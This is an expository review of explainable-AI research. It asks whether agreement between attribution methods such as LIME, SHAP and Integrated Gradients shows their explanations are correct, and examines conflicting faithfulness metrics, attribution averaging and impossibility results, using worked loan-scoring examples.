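Applied researchers often assume that more agreement is better. According to *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on classifying time series, high agreement between attribution methods suggests that the features they highlight are "truly influential" and not artefacts of one technique. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) reject this inference and advise practitioners to stop judging explanations by how well they agree with one another.

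Suppose LIME and Integrated Gradients both rank debt as the most important feature for a loan applicant. Their agreement supports that ranking only if they measure the same quantity and do not share their errors. If they measure different quantities, their agreement can't confirm a ranking, because there is no single true one. The second method repeats the first one's mistakes if they share their errors.

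### The argument from independent routes

Scientists trust a result more when several experiments with different weaknesses all produce it. The biologist Richard Levins wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". Schuster and Boge apply this idea to attribution methods in *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025). LIME, SHAP and gradient heatmaps each distort the model in their own way, so a finding that appears in all of them is unlikely to be an artefact of one.

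Agreement between two methods can be strong evidence that they are right. Suppose each method picks the most important of four loan features 60% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. If their errors are independent, both are right 36% of the time and both make the same mistake about 5% of the time. So when they agree, they are right about 87% of the time.

Schuster and Boge turn the idea into a criterion with two parts. Methods with the same goal should produce

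1. the same explanation for the same model or prediction, and
2. different explanations for different models or predictions.

For two methods $A$ and $B$ that explain single predictions, this becomes

$$d\big(\Phi^{A}(z),\,T(\Phi^{B}(z))\big)<\varepsilon,\qquad d'(z,z')>\gamma\;\Rightarrow\;d\big(\Phi^{A}(z),\,T(\Phi^{B}(z'))\big)>\eta$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are input-output pairs, $d$ is a distance between explanations, and $d'$ is a distance between predictions. $T$ converts one method's scores into a form comparable with the other's. The thresholds $\varepsilon$, $\gamma$ and $\eta$ depend on the context. A parallel version compares whole models.

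The second part rules out methods that agree because they ignore the model. For example, two methods that both score each feature by how unusual the applicant's value is would agree about every applicant, and would still agree if the bank replaced its model with one that had random weights. Only the version for whole models detects this, because the scores differ between applicants. Schuster and Boge cite an experiment in which several kinds of heatmap looked strikingly similar for trained image classifiers and for untrained networks with random weights. Agreement among such heatmaps reveals little about what a network has learned.

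Taken literally, the second part is too strict. Two applicants with very different incomes may both fail because of debt, and their explanations should then be similar. Schuster and Boge therefore offer a weaker version, which only requires that similar explanations for very different cases be improbable. They also require each method to pass the same two-part test on its own before anyone compares it with others, because erratic methods could agree by chance.

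Methods can meet all of these requirements and still be wrong. If two methods both doubled the true score for debt, they would agree with each other and respond to changes in the model. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not ensure correctness, and they propose their criterion as a necessary but not sufficient condition for trust.

### One function and four correct answers

The criterion applies only to methods with the same goal, but Schuster and Boge define goals broadly. They rule out comparing an explanation of a whole model with an explanation of one prediction, yet treat the overlap between SHAP, LIME and heatmaps as a possible robust explanation. Methods that explain the same prediction can still measure different things.

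Take the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2^2$ at the point (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). The output is 1 at the point and 0 at the baseline. Four methods give these scores:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 1 | 2 | How fast the output changes as the feature grows in proportion to its size |
| Removing one feature at a time | 1 | 1 | How much the output falls if only this feature returns to the baseline |
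| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | The feature's average contribution over both orders of adding the features |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 | The feature's share of the rise as both features grow together from the baseline |

The partial derivatives are $x_2^2$ and $2x_1x_2$, which equal 1 and 2 at (1, 1). Setting either feature to zero removes the whole output, so removal gives 1 and 1. For the Shapley values, whichever feature is added second contributes the whole output, so each gets half. Along the straight line from the baseline, the derivatives at $(\alpha,\alpha)$ are $\alpha^2$ and $2\alpha^2$, which integrate to 1/3 and 2/3. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) derives the splits for Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients at any input.

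All four answers are exact, so averaging has no errors to cancel. The mean scores are 0.71 for $x_1$ and 1.04 for $x_2$. Removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 1, not 0.71. Raising $x_2$ by 1% raises the output by about 2%, not 1.04%. The two means sum to 1.75, although the output rose by only 1. The mathematical guarantee for averaging applies to error against a single target, but these four answers each have a different target.

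Some researchers think one of these answers is better than another. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) considers $x_1^{100}x_2$ at (2, 2), where Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ 100/101 of the output and the Shapley value gives it half. It calls the uneven split more equitable. An officer who wants to know which inputs the output depends on might still prefer the equal split, because the output falls to zero if either input is removed. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) shows that Integrated Gradients is the only method that splits products of powers in proportion to their exponents and meets a continuity condition, so anyone who requires both has chosen it regardless of whether another method agrees.

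Methods with different targets can also agree for purely mathematical reasons. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) explains that Integrated Gradients and Shapley values coincide when a function is a sum of one-feature terms, or when it is linear in each feature separately. With $x_1x_2$ in place of $x_1x_2^2$, both give each feature exactly half. This agreement follows from the shape of the function, so neither result confirms the other. It could still be a useful hint to a bank that its model has roughly that shape between the baseline and the applicant.

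Neely and colleagues similarly object to treating *low* agreement as a sign of bad explanations. A ranking reflects only a small part of a model's behaviour, so many different rankings may be equally faithful. If there were one ideal ranking, the low correlations in their experiments would mean that at most one of their methods came close to it. They reject that assumption instead of the methods. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) adds that even similar explanations do not always have correlated rankings. The function above supports their position, because applying Schuster and Boge's criterion strictly would mean distrusting four correct answers. The criterion makes more sense if "the same goal" means the same quantity, measured from the same baseline.

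### Relatives add votes, not evidence

Even when methods share a target, their agreement is weaker evidence if they make the same mistakes. In the earlier calculation, two methods with independent errors were right 87% of the time when they agreed. If the second method always gives the same answer as the first, they are right only 60% of the time. Errors that tend towards the same wrong answer also weaken the evidence. If the methods miss the right feature independently but both pick debt whenever they miss it, they are right only 69% of the time when they agree.

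Krishna and colleagues found that plain gradient agrees strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input with Integrated Gradients. The methods in each pair are closely related. SmoothGrad averages plain gradients, and with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients can equal Gradient×Input up to a constant factor. For the function $x_1x_2^2$, multiplying both inputs by $\alpha$ multiplies the gradient by $\alpha^2$, and the integral of $\alpha^2$ from 0 to 1 is 1/3. Integrated Gradients therefore gives one third of the Gradient×Input scores at every input, so the two methods always rank the features the same way.

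Similar identities hold for neural networks. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, point out that the basic version of layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same result as Gradient×Input on networks with ReLU units, which set negative signals to zero. A version of DeepLIFT also gives this result if the baseline is zero and the network has no bias terms. Sarpong and Commey note that someone who only compares heatmaps cannot see these equivalences. A data scientist who runs all three methods on such a network may mistake one calculation repeated three times for independent confirmation of an attribution.

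Neely and colleagues' measurements suggest that agreement between methods depends more on sharing a calculation than on sharing a name. They compared five methods using Kendall's rank correlation, averaged over ten combinations of two language networks and five datasets. The correlation was 0.65 between Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, which builds on it, and 0.61 between DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both supposed to approximate Shapley values, but their correlation was only 0.28, the same as between LIME and Integrated Gradients. Part of the reason may be that Grad-SHAP inherits Integrated Gradients' way of splitting interactions, which differs from Shapley's. Neely and colleagues left comparisons between a method and its own SHAP version out of their averages across method pairs, because such similar algorithms would have inflated agreement.

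Duplicates can also change an aggregate explanation. Suppose the bank averages M1, M2 and M3, then adds two more methods that always return M1's scores:

| | Income | Debt | Account age | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, M2 and M3 once each | 0.20 | −0.32 | 0.20 | −0.22 |
| M1 three times, M2 and M3 once | 0.32 | −0.31 | 0.18 | −0.15 |

Income moves from a tie for third place to first, although the bank has learned nothing new about its model. An officer might even be more confident in the second row, because three of the five methods put income first. Voting rules such as Borda and Kemeny-Young have the same weakness.

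For less extreme cases, a standard formula gives the number of independent methods that $k$ related ones are worth:

$$k_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between any two methods' errors, and all methods are equally accurate. With $\rho=0.8$, averaging five methods reduces the error no more than averaging 1.2 independent ones would. The bank would need the true scores to measure $\rho$. It cannot work out $\rho$ from the attributions alone, since two methods may match closely either because both are accurate or because both are wrong in the same way.

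Removing obvious duplicates helps. *DeepFaith* (2025) removes duplicates from the output of several existing methods, filters the rest, and uses what remains as examples to train a network to produce explanations. This would deal with the two copies of M1, but not with two methods that look different and miss the same kind of effect.

If a bank uses consensus training to make its network's plain gradient and Integrated Gradients attributions match, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, because the training rewarded it. Agreement between methods outside the loss is stronger evidence, provided they are not closely related to the methods in it. In the PEAR experiments, for example, SmoothGrad was outside the loss but did not meet this condition, because the closely related plain gradient was in it.

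### What unrelated methods can agree about

Agreement can still be evidence, because when methods that measure different quantities share their top features, the coincidence needs an explanation. *XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for comparing explanations, makes this case with the German Credit data, where loan length, loan amount and the status of the applicant's checking account showed similar patterns across methods. The paper claims only that such a pattern is less likely to be an artefact of one technique, and does not treat it as proof that the model has learned a correct or causal relationship. That claim is reasonable, but the support for it is weaker than the number of methods suggests, because two of the three attribution methods the paper discusses, TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP, both compute Shapley values.

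Methods with different targets should also agree on a feature that the model does not use at all. Its gradient is zero, removing it changes nothing, and its Integrated Gradients score is zero. Its Shapley value is zero too, as long as the replacement values ignore correlations between features. So if several exact methods give debt a score other than zero, the model uses debt. But a feature that the model uses can still score zero. For example, if the model's output stops changing once income passes some limit, the gradient for income is zero for an applicant above that limit.

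Koenen and Wright's simulations support this reply. They trained networks on artificial data with 20 features, only half of which affected the outcome, and checked how well each method's ten highest-ranked features matched the ten that mattered. The plain gradient separated the features that mattered from the rest almost perfectly when effects were linear or the features were categorical. Methods based on Shapley values were the most reliable overall. These methods measure different quantities and can give the same feature very different scores, but they often identified the same features as important.

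A bank can use agreement in the same limited way. If LIME and Integrated Gradients both rank debt among the top features, an officer has good reason to tell the applicant that debt mattered, but much less reason to report that it lowered the score by 0.32 or mattered slightly more than income.

### Tests on models with known attributions

Testing whether agreement predicts correctness requires models whose true attributions are known, and Koenen and Wright come closest to this. In a separate set of simulations, they generated outcomes as the sum of 12 features' individual effects plus noise, so they knew each feature's contribution in every case. They trained 200 networks per setting and correlated each method's scores with the known contributions over 1,000 test cases.

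Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, with the average as the baseline, agreed closely with the Shapley-based methods, and all of them matched the known contributions well. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad also gave similar results, but for continuous features their correlations with the contributions varied around zero. Methods could therefore agree whether or not they were correct. The gradient methods were almost bound to fail here, because the correct gradient of a linear effect is the same in every case, and a constant cannot track contributions that vary.

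Choosing a different ground truth reverses the result. *OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark for attribution methods, compares explanations of logistic regressions with known ground-truth explanations. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME ranked as the most faithful. A logistic regression's coefficients are rates of change, so methods that measure rates should do well when the coefficients are the ground truth. Koenen and Wright object that gradients are the wrong standard for methods that divide a total among features. A study of whether agreement predicts correctness would therefore have to define correctness first. Koenen and Wright's simulations also leave out interactions and correlated features, the conditions under which methods conflict most.

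Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, report that methods can agree with one another and still match the effects of interventions poorly. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, into thousands of separate features. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from 116 of these features whether a film review was positive, and explained the probe with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of Gradient×Input. They then increased each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how far the model's preference shifted between the words "wonderful" and "awful".

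The rankings from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.28 for SHAP and Integrated Gradients and 0.20 for Gradient×Input, and none of the three significantly predicted the direction of the effects. With a linear probe, the three methods are algebraically identical, so they agreed perfectly, but their correlation with effect size was still only 0.26. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement is not evidence of causal faithfulness.

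That conclusion needs a qualification, because the methods explained the probe while the interventions measured GPT-2. The linear probe's attributions are exact by construction, so the poor match must come from differences between what the probe uses and what drives GPT-2's choice of words. The experiment shows that agreement about one model is weak evidence about another, but it doesn't show that the methods were unfaithful to the probe. It also provides a small example of how counting related methods separately can inflate the number of significant results. For the linear probe, the paper reports four significant results out of eight in one place and two out of four in another, because the larger count includes the result shared by three identical methods three times.

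No one seems to have directly tested how strongly agreement between methods is associated with correct explanations, and Schuster and Boge leave this to future work. To test it, researchers would run several unrelated methods, with the same target and baseline, on models whose correct attribution scores are known. For each prediction, they would record how closely the methods agree and how far each method's scores are from the correct ones. If the errors were consistently smaller where agreement was higher, a bank could treat agreement as a rough measure of reliability. The comparison should be between predictions of similar difficulty, because Jukić and colleagues found less agreement on both easy and hard texts than on ambiguous ones.

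The materials for this test already exist. *AttributionLab* (2023) provides artificial settings in which the correct attributions are known, and the methods still disagreed there. It scores them by precision, the share of an attribution that falls on the right features, and recall, the share of the right features that it covers. A bank could also build its own test by fitting a model to its applicants' data that adds up one curve per feature, so that every feature's contribution is known. It could then check whether its methods are more accurate for the applicants on whom they agree. The results would apply to the bank's real model only to the extent that it also behaves like a sum of separate effects.

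## Whether faithfulness scores can show that a consensus is better

If agreement between methods is only weak evidence, researchers need other evidence that merging attributions or retraining a network improves explanations, and they usually offer faithfulness scores. But faithfulness measures conflict too. A bank's merged attribution may score better than the originals on one measure and worse than one of them on another. Those who rely on the scores treat them as rough measurements of a single quality. Others argue that each measure tests its own claim about the model, so a better score supports only that claim.

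### Why faithfulness measures conflict

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) construct a model for which three common measures each favour a different attribution. The model has four features and gives a score of 20. Resetting one feature at a time lowers this by 12, 3, 2 and 1. In this example, infidelity compares each feature's attribution score with the drop from resetting that feature alone. Sufficiency keeps only the two highest-ranked features and measures how far the model's score falls, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness removes those two features instead, so a large drop is good.

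| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) describes single resets perfectly, but keeping just its top two features gives a score of only 1. Averaging the three attributions does not settle the conflict, because their mean has an infidelity of 11.5, which is lower than their average infidelity of 17.8 but far from 0.

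Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight measures in a common form and trace the conflicts to three choices: which altered inputs a test compares with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how the test combines the responses into one number.

The choice of which inputs to remove matters most when features can stand in for one another. For example, a model might reject anyone who has either high debt or late payments. If an applicant has both, an attribution with only debt at the top scores badly on comprehensiveness, because removing the debt changes nothing, but well on sufficiency, because debt alone still leads to a rejection.

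A faithfulness test also needs values to replace the ones it removes. If a linear model subtracts 0.02 for each thousand of debt, resetting a debt of 10 thousand to zero raises the output by 0.20, while resetting it to an average of 5 thousand raises it by 0.10. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero predicts a change of 0.20, which is exactly right in the first case and twice the actual change in the second. The test therefore favours attribution methods that use the same replacement values as it does.

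The way a test combines responses can also reverse a ranking. Infidelity squares the errors, so one large error can outweigh many small ones, whereas faithfulness correlation does not depend on scale.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of these conflicts are not measurement errors, because each measure computes its own quantity exactly. An explanation is faithful only if it makes a true claim about the model, but a list of scores does not specify the claim. A reader can take the list as a prediction of how the output will change, as a ranking, or as a selection of important features. If Shanklin and colleagues are right, combining several faithfulness measures into one grade would be like averaging a rate with a total.

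### How far the measures conflict in practice

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) at the US bank Capital One had already compared three faithfulness measures in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*. They explained linear models and small neural networks on five tabular datasets, including German Credit, using Deep SHAP, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients with four baselines each. They added a set of random scores and repeated everything three times, which gave 39 sets of explanations per neural network. Each linear model had 42, because its coefficients also supplied exact attributions.

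The three measures work very differently:

- Ablation disturbs the features in order of importance and records how much the model's performance falls.
- Prediction gap adds noise to the top $k$ features and records how much the prediction changes.
- Bottleneck distance alters no inputs. It compares the overall shape of each set of explanations with the other sets, and the set closest to the rest gets the best score.

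Barr and colleagues first checked the measures. They took the exact attributions of a logistic regression on artificial data and shuffled a growing share of them between cases, which necessarily made the set less faithful. Only the ablation score worsened steadily. Bottleneck distance barely changed until they had shuffled more than half of the attributions, and prediction gap did not follow the decline consistently.

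They then ranked the explanations on all five datasets and concluded that there was little consensus between the measures. Their list of the top three explanations under each measure supports a narrower conclusion, because ablation and prediction gap put the same three in the same order on every dataset, although they differed further down the rankings. Bottleneck distance shared only 4 of its 15 top-three choices with them, about as many as the three or four that random choices would have shared.

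Near the top of the rankings, the conflict was between two measures that disturb inputs and bottleneck distance, which favors explanations similar to the others. That makes bottleneck distance closer to an agreement metric than to a test of faithfulness. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure faithfulness directly and will probably select a poor explanation if most candidates are poor. If a bank used it to evaluate a merged attribution, the score would reflect how typical that attribution was.

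Even a single measure can give different rankings under different settings. Barr and colleagues used prediction gap to compare baselines for Integrated Gradients on a dataset of emails with 57 features. Emails from the opposite class were the best baseline when the noise affected up to 11 features, a sample of the training data was best for 12 to 41 features, and the median was best for more than 41. With one kind of noise, random scores ranked above Integrated Gradients with the median baseline.

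Chan, Kong and Guanqing, in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, also report that measures rank explanations in conflicting ways. The problem extends beyond input attributions. A post on the forum LessWrong, *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, describes similar sensitivity to experimental details in tests of circuits, the parts of a language model that researchers believe carry out a particular task.

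### Letting the purpose narrow the choice

A bank can narrow the choice of measure by asking what the explanation needs to do. Shanklin and colleagues apply this idea to the notices in which US lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The reasons must be accurate, and the notices are meant to discourage discrimination and help applicants correct errors or improve their applications.

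Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to generate such notices. Their procedure groups related features into factors, uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant and an approved reference profile among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be just above the approval threshold, because the notice is meant to tell the applicant why the application fell short. The Wells Fargo illustration used a much stronger profile, at a favourable 75th percentile on every predictor. The length of the notice also gives a reason to choose a particular value of $k$, since a bank that sends four reasons should test the top four.

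The purpose does not settle how to treat interactions. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. But correcting the applicant's credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the credit use figure were a mistake in the bank's records, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

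| | Credit history | Credit use | Missed payments | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Resetting one factor | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Mean of the two | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |

Averaging the two attributions produces a three-way tie for two places in the notice, so the bank still has to decide what a principal reason is. Shanklin and colleagues point out that single resets are not always better. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, resetting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit.

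Their proposal is useful in disputes over merging because a bank that has to justify its measure before seeing the results cannot pick the one that makes its merged attribution look best. However, they apply the proposal to only one procedure, examine only its comparisons in detail, and do not test whether notices chosen this way help applicants more.

### Similar scores for conflicting explanations of language models

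Attributions can also conflict when their faithfulness scores are about the same. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to classify film reviews as positive or negative and, before or after each answer, to score every word or list the most important ones. They compared these self-explanations with LIME and with occlusion, which removes one word at a time. ChatGPT's explanations did about as well as the other two on several faithfulness measures, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but differed greatly from them according to agreement metrics.

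One possible reason is that several different explanations really were equally faithful. Another is that the tests could not distinguish between them. Huang and colleagues report that ChatGPT's predictions were not fine-grained enough for meaningful tests. If removing any one of ten words leaves its stated confidence at 0.8, occlusion gives all ten words a score of zero. A test that removes one word at a time then cannot distinguish a good ranking of those words from a bad one. Equal faithfulness scores from such a test do not justify averaging the explanations.

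That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, and newer studies of language models often examine explanations written in sentences instead of word scores. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two faithfulness measures disagreed on 36% to 54% of explanations for common-sense questions across four models. Two unrelated measures that each passed half of the explanations would disagree on 50% of them. Some of the disagreement arises because one measure is stricter. With the largest Llama model, 131 explanations failed only the stricter measure, and 37 failed only the other.

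*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports much closer agreement between three measures of how an intervention changes a language model's output, with correlations of at least 0.67. Two of them, the change in a probability and the change in its logarithm, ranked cases almost identically. The agreement fits the analysis by Shanklin and colleagues, since the measures score the same interventions and differ only in how they express the result. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines another source of variation, the classifier that judges a model's written reasoning.

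### What a fair test requires

Decker and colleagues chose their weights to lower infidelity, which gives their aggregate an advantage on that measure. Doing well on it is therefore only limited evidence that the aggregate describes the model better in other respects.

The first loan example shows the problem. The best weights for predicting single resets produced an aggregate of (0.30, −0.39, 0.09, −0.21), with an infidelity close to zero. Suppose we now learn that late payments only count against people with high debt. The single resets stay the same, but resetting debt and late payments together raises the output by 0.40, because clearing the debt already removes the penalty for late payments. These are the predictions for the joint reset:

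| | Predicted rise | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised aggregate | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| M1 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| M2 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| M3 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

M1 and M3 both beat the aggregate here, although both were much worse at predicting single resets.

A fair test has to use alterations that weren't used to choose the weights, as Decker and colleagues did. This guards against weights that fit the sample by luck, but the test is still circular because the new alterations come from the same distribution and the measure is the same. The test therefore also needs a different measure, fixed in advance, such as Decker and colleagues' pixel-removal test. The weights optimised for infidelity no longer scored best on that test.

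The aggregate must also be compared with the best single method, because averaging is already guaranteed to do at least as well as the average method. The bank should choose the best method separately for each applicant, using the same alterations it uses to set the weights. Otherwise the aggregate may do better only because it selects methods better, even if merging them adds nothing.

Consensus training needs a further safeguard because it changes the model, which can lower infidelity without improving the explanations. Infidelity is in squared units of the model's output, so halving all the outputs and attribution scores would cut it to a quarter. A network that gave every applicant the same approval score would have zero infidelity if its attributions were also zero. Researchers should therefore divide infidelity by the average squared change in the output and also report the network's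 accuracy.

### Tests with known contributions

Researchers who generate their own data can avoid some disputes about measures, because they know how much each feature contributed. Koenen and Wright's simulations did not include merged attributions, but they help show which methods would belong in an average.

Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines cause most of the conflict. When they scaled continuous features to a mean of zero and gave each category its own column, most methods produced similar patterns of scores. The exceptions were the plain gradient, its related methods and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation. Without that scaling, methods with a built-in baseline of zero became less accurate, especially for nonlinear effects, while methods that allow a choice of baseline remained accurate when they used the feature averages. A bank could therefore fix some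 inaccurate attributions by changing the baseline, whereas averaging attributions across methods would mix their errors into the accurate ones.

Suppose a bank standardises and averages the scores from two methods, one that correlates perfectly with the known contributions and another that, like the plain gradient for continuous features, is uncorrelated with them. The average would have a correlation of 0.71 with the known contributions. With three perfect methods and one uncorrelated method, the correlation would be 0.95. Averaging limits the damage from a poor choice of method, but leaving out the unsuitable method would be better.

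Whether a method is suitable depends on the task. The plain gradient did well at picking out the features that mattered, but Koenen and Wright found that Integrated Gradients and similar methods with a single average baseline had clear weaknesses at this. An average of attributions that suits one of these tasks could therefore be a poor choice for the other, even with the same network and data.

These tests also have a weakness as evidence of faithfulness, because the known contributions describe the process that generated the data rather than the network. A network may fail to learn a feature's weak effect, and a faithful attribution should then give that feature a score near zero. Koenen and Wright expected good methods to detect weak effects less accurately for this reason. If averaging raised the score of a feature that the network had ignored, the scores would be closer to the known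 contributions but less faithful to the network. The simulations also cannot show whether merging helps when features interact.

### What merging cannot recover

Attributions can't reliably answer some questions about a model, and merging them doesn't help if every method misses the same information. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of this kind for methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete here if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline values. It is linear if the attribution for a sum of terms is the sum of the terms' attributions, and a term that uses only one feature counts only towards that feature.

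Take a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near the applicant, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise the approval score. Someone answers it from the attribution by any rule they like. Let TPR be the probability of correctly answering yes when the true answer is yes, and TNR the probability of correctly answering no when it is no, each for the least favourable model in the class. Then

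$$\mathrm{TNR}\le 1-\mathrm{TPR}$$

A person who ignored the attribution and said yes 70% of the time would have a TPR of 0.7 and a TNR of 0.3, which reaches this limit. So in the worst case, the attribution is no better than guessing. The theorem requires a class of models rich enough that a model's behavior can change away from the applicant while staying the same nearby. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

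Two loan models show how this can happen. Each adds a term for income that is zero at zero income. In model A, the term rises by 0.01 for every thousand of income. In model B, it rises by 0.012 per thousand up to 35 thousand, then falls by 0.004 per thousand. For an applicant who earns 40 thousand, both terms equal 0.40, so with a baseline of zero, every complete and linear method gives income a score of 0.40 in both models. But a pay rise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B.

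A fixed weighted average of complete and linear methods is itself complete and linear if the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. With a shared baseline distribution,

$$\sum_i\sum_j w_j\Phi^{(j)}_i=\sum_j w_j\big(f(x)-\mathbb E f(X')\big)=f(x)-\mathbb E f(X')$$

where $X'$ is a draw from the baseline distribution. If the methods use different baselines, their average is complete for the corresponding mixture of baselines. The theorem therefore applies to a fixed average of SHAP and Integrated Gradients just as it does to either method alone.

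Many published aggregates do not meet these conditions. Rescaling each attribution breaks completeness, a vote discards the scores, and Decker and colleagues' weights change with each prediction. But if every attribution being combined came from a complete and linear method, they would all be identical, and none of these aggregates would help with the two loan models.

Adding the plain gradient brings in new information, since it gives income 0.01 in model A and −0.004 in model B. An equal average with Integrated Gradients gives 0.205 and 0.198. Both averages are positive and nearly the same, so the applicant can't use them to tell whether a pay rise would help, which only the gradient showed. The bank would do better to report the gradient separately, or to raise the income slightly and run the model again.

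Consensus training could avoid the theorem by restricting the models. If a model's income term has a constant slope, a score of 0.40 for an income of 40 thousand, against a baseline of zero, implies a slope of 0.01 per thousand. But consensus training only pushes a network towards linearity, so inferring the slope from the score could still fail for a particular applicant.

Ordinary attributions can also fail on simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and a positive result for scores given to groups. These results offer some support for grouping features.

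### How far the evidence supports a gain

The evidence supports a modest gain from aggregation over picking a method at random. Whether an average beats the best single method depends on the methods and the test, as the mixed results for the plain mean show. Optimised weights have done better, but their most consistent gains are on the measures they were designed to improve. Averaging is therefore a reasonable default for a bank that cannot tell which of several comparable methods is best. If the bank can define the explanation's purpose and test the methods against it, it has little reason to expect an average to beat the method that tests best.

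Much less evidence supports consensus training. PEAR's random-feature test showed only that most attributions had not become meaningless, and the study of networks trained to produce consistent heatmaps of brain scans found no consistent gain in faithfulness. In principle, a list of scores should describe a more linear network better, but the PEAR experiments did not test this. Researchers could test it by training networks with different weights on agreement and measuring scaled infidelity for an attribution method not used in the loss, such as KernelSHAP. They would need to alter several features at once, because changing one at a time would not reveal whether interactions between features had become weaker.

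## What a merged explanation says about uncertainty

Researchers disagree about whether merging attributions removes noise or removes a warning. In the loan example, income and account age both have an average score of 0.20, but the scores behind the averages are very different:

| | Average | Lowest score | Highest score | Methods with a positive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 2 of 3 |
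| Account age | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 3 of 3 |
| Debt | −0.32 | −0.45 | −0.20 | 0 of 3 |
| Late payments | −0.22 | −0.30 | −0.05 | 0 of 3 |

All three methods count account age in the applicant's favor, but M3 counts income against the applicant. A bank officer who saw only the averages would have no reason to check how the model treats income. Dividing each average by the spread of its scores would rank account age higher, but the officer still wouldn't know why.

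The averages would be uncertain even if the methods disagreed only because of noise. Suppose the three methods give independent, unbiased estimates of one true score, with normally distributed errors. The 95% confidence interval would run from −0.55 to 0.95 for income and from −0.25 to 0.65 for account age, so three estimates would not be enough to establish that either feature helped. If the methods measure different quantities, these intervals are meaningless, and the officer needs to see the scores separately.

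### Three sources of variation

Scores for the same applicant can vary between attribution methods, between repeated runs of one method, and between models that are about equally accurate. Averaging works best for repeated runs of one method, because they all estimate the same quantity. LIME and KernelSHAP rely on random samples, so their scores differ slightly from run to run. Averaging four times as many runs halves the typical error.

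Feature attributions can vary much more between separately trained models than between repeated runs of an explanation method. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by three independent researchers, compared the two on data with 30 features. Across repeated runs of KernelSHAP, the order of 11% of feature pairs was unstable when the replacement values came from 50 cases, and 4% when they came from 200. Across 20 separately trained neural networks, the order of 87% of pairs was unstable.

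Agreement between methods gives no information about this variation between models. Suppose that every applicant's monthly repayments are 2% of their debt. Model A subtracts 0.02 from the approval score for each thousand of debt and does not use repayments. Model B subtracts 0.001 for each unit of monthly repayments and does not use debt. Both models subtract 0.20 for an applicant who owes 10 thousand and repays 200 a month, and they make identical predictions for everyone.

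The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP (with replacement values that ignore correlations) all assign a score of zero to repayments in model A and to debt in model B. The methods agree about each model, but the two models have opposite explanations. Running more methods on model A would not reveal this difference between the models.

### How much explanations vary between accurate models

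Caraker and colleagues looked for this kind of variation in 77 public datasets. For each dataset, they trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP value. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of correlated features appeared in the less common order in three or more of the 20 models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. They used TreeSHAP, which gives the same scores every time for the same model, so the changes in feature order came from differences between the models.

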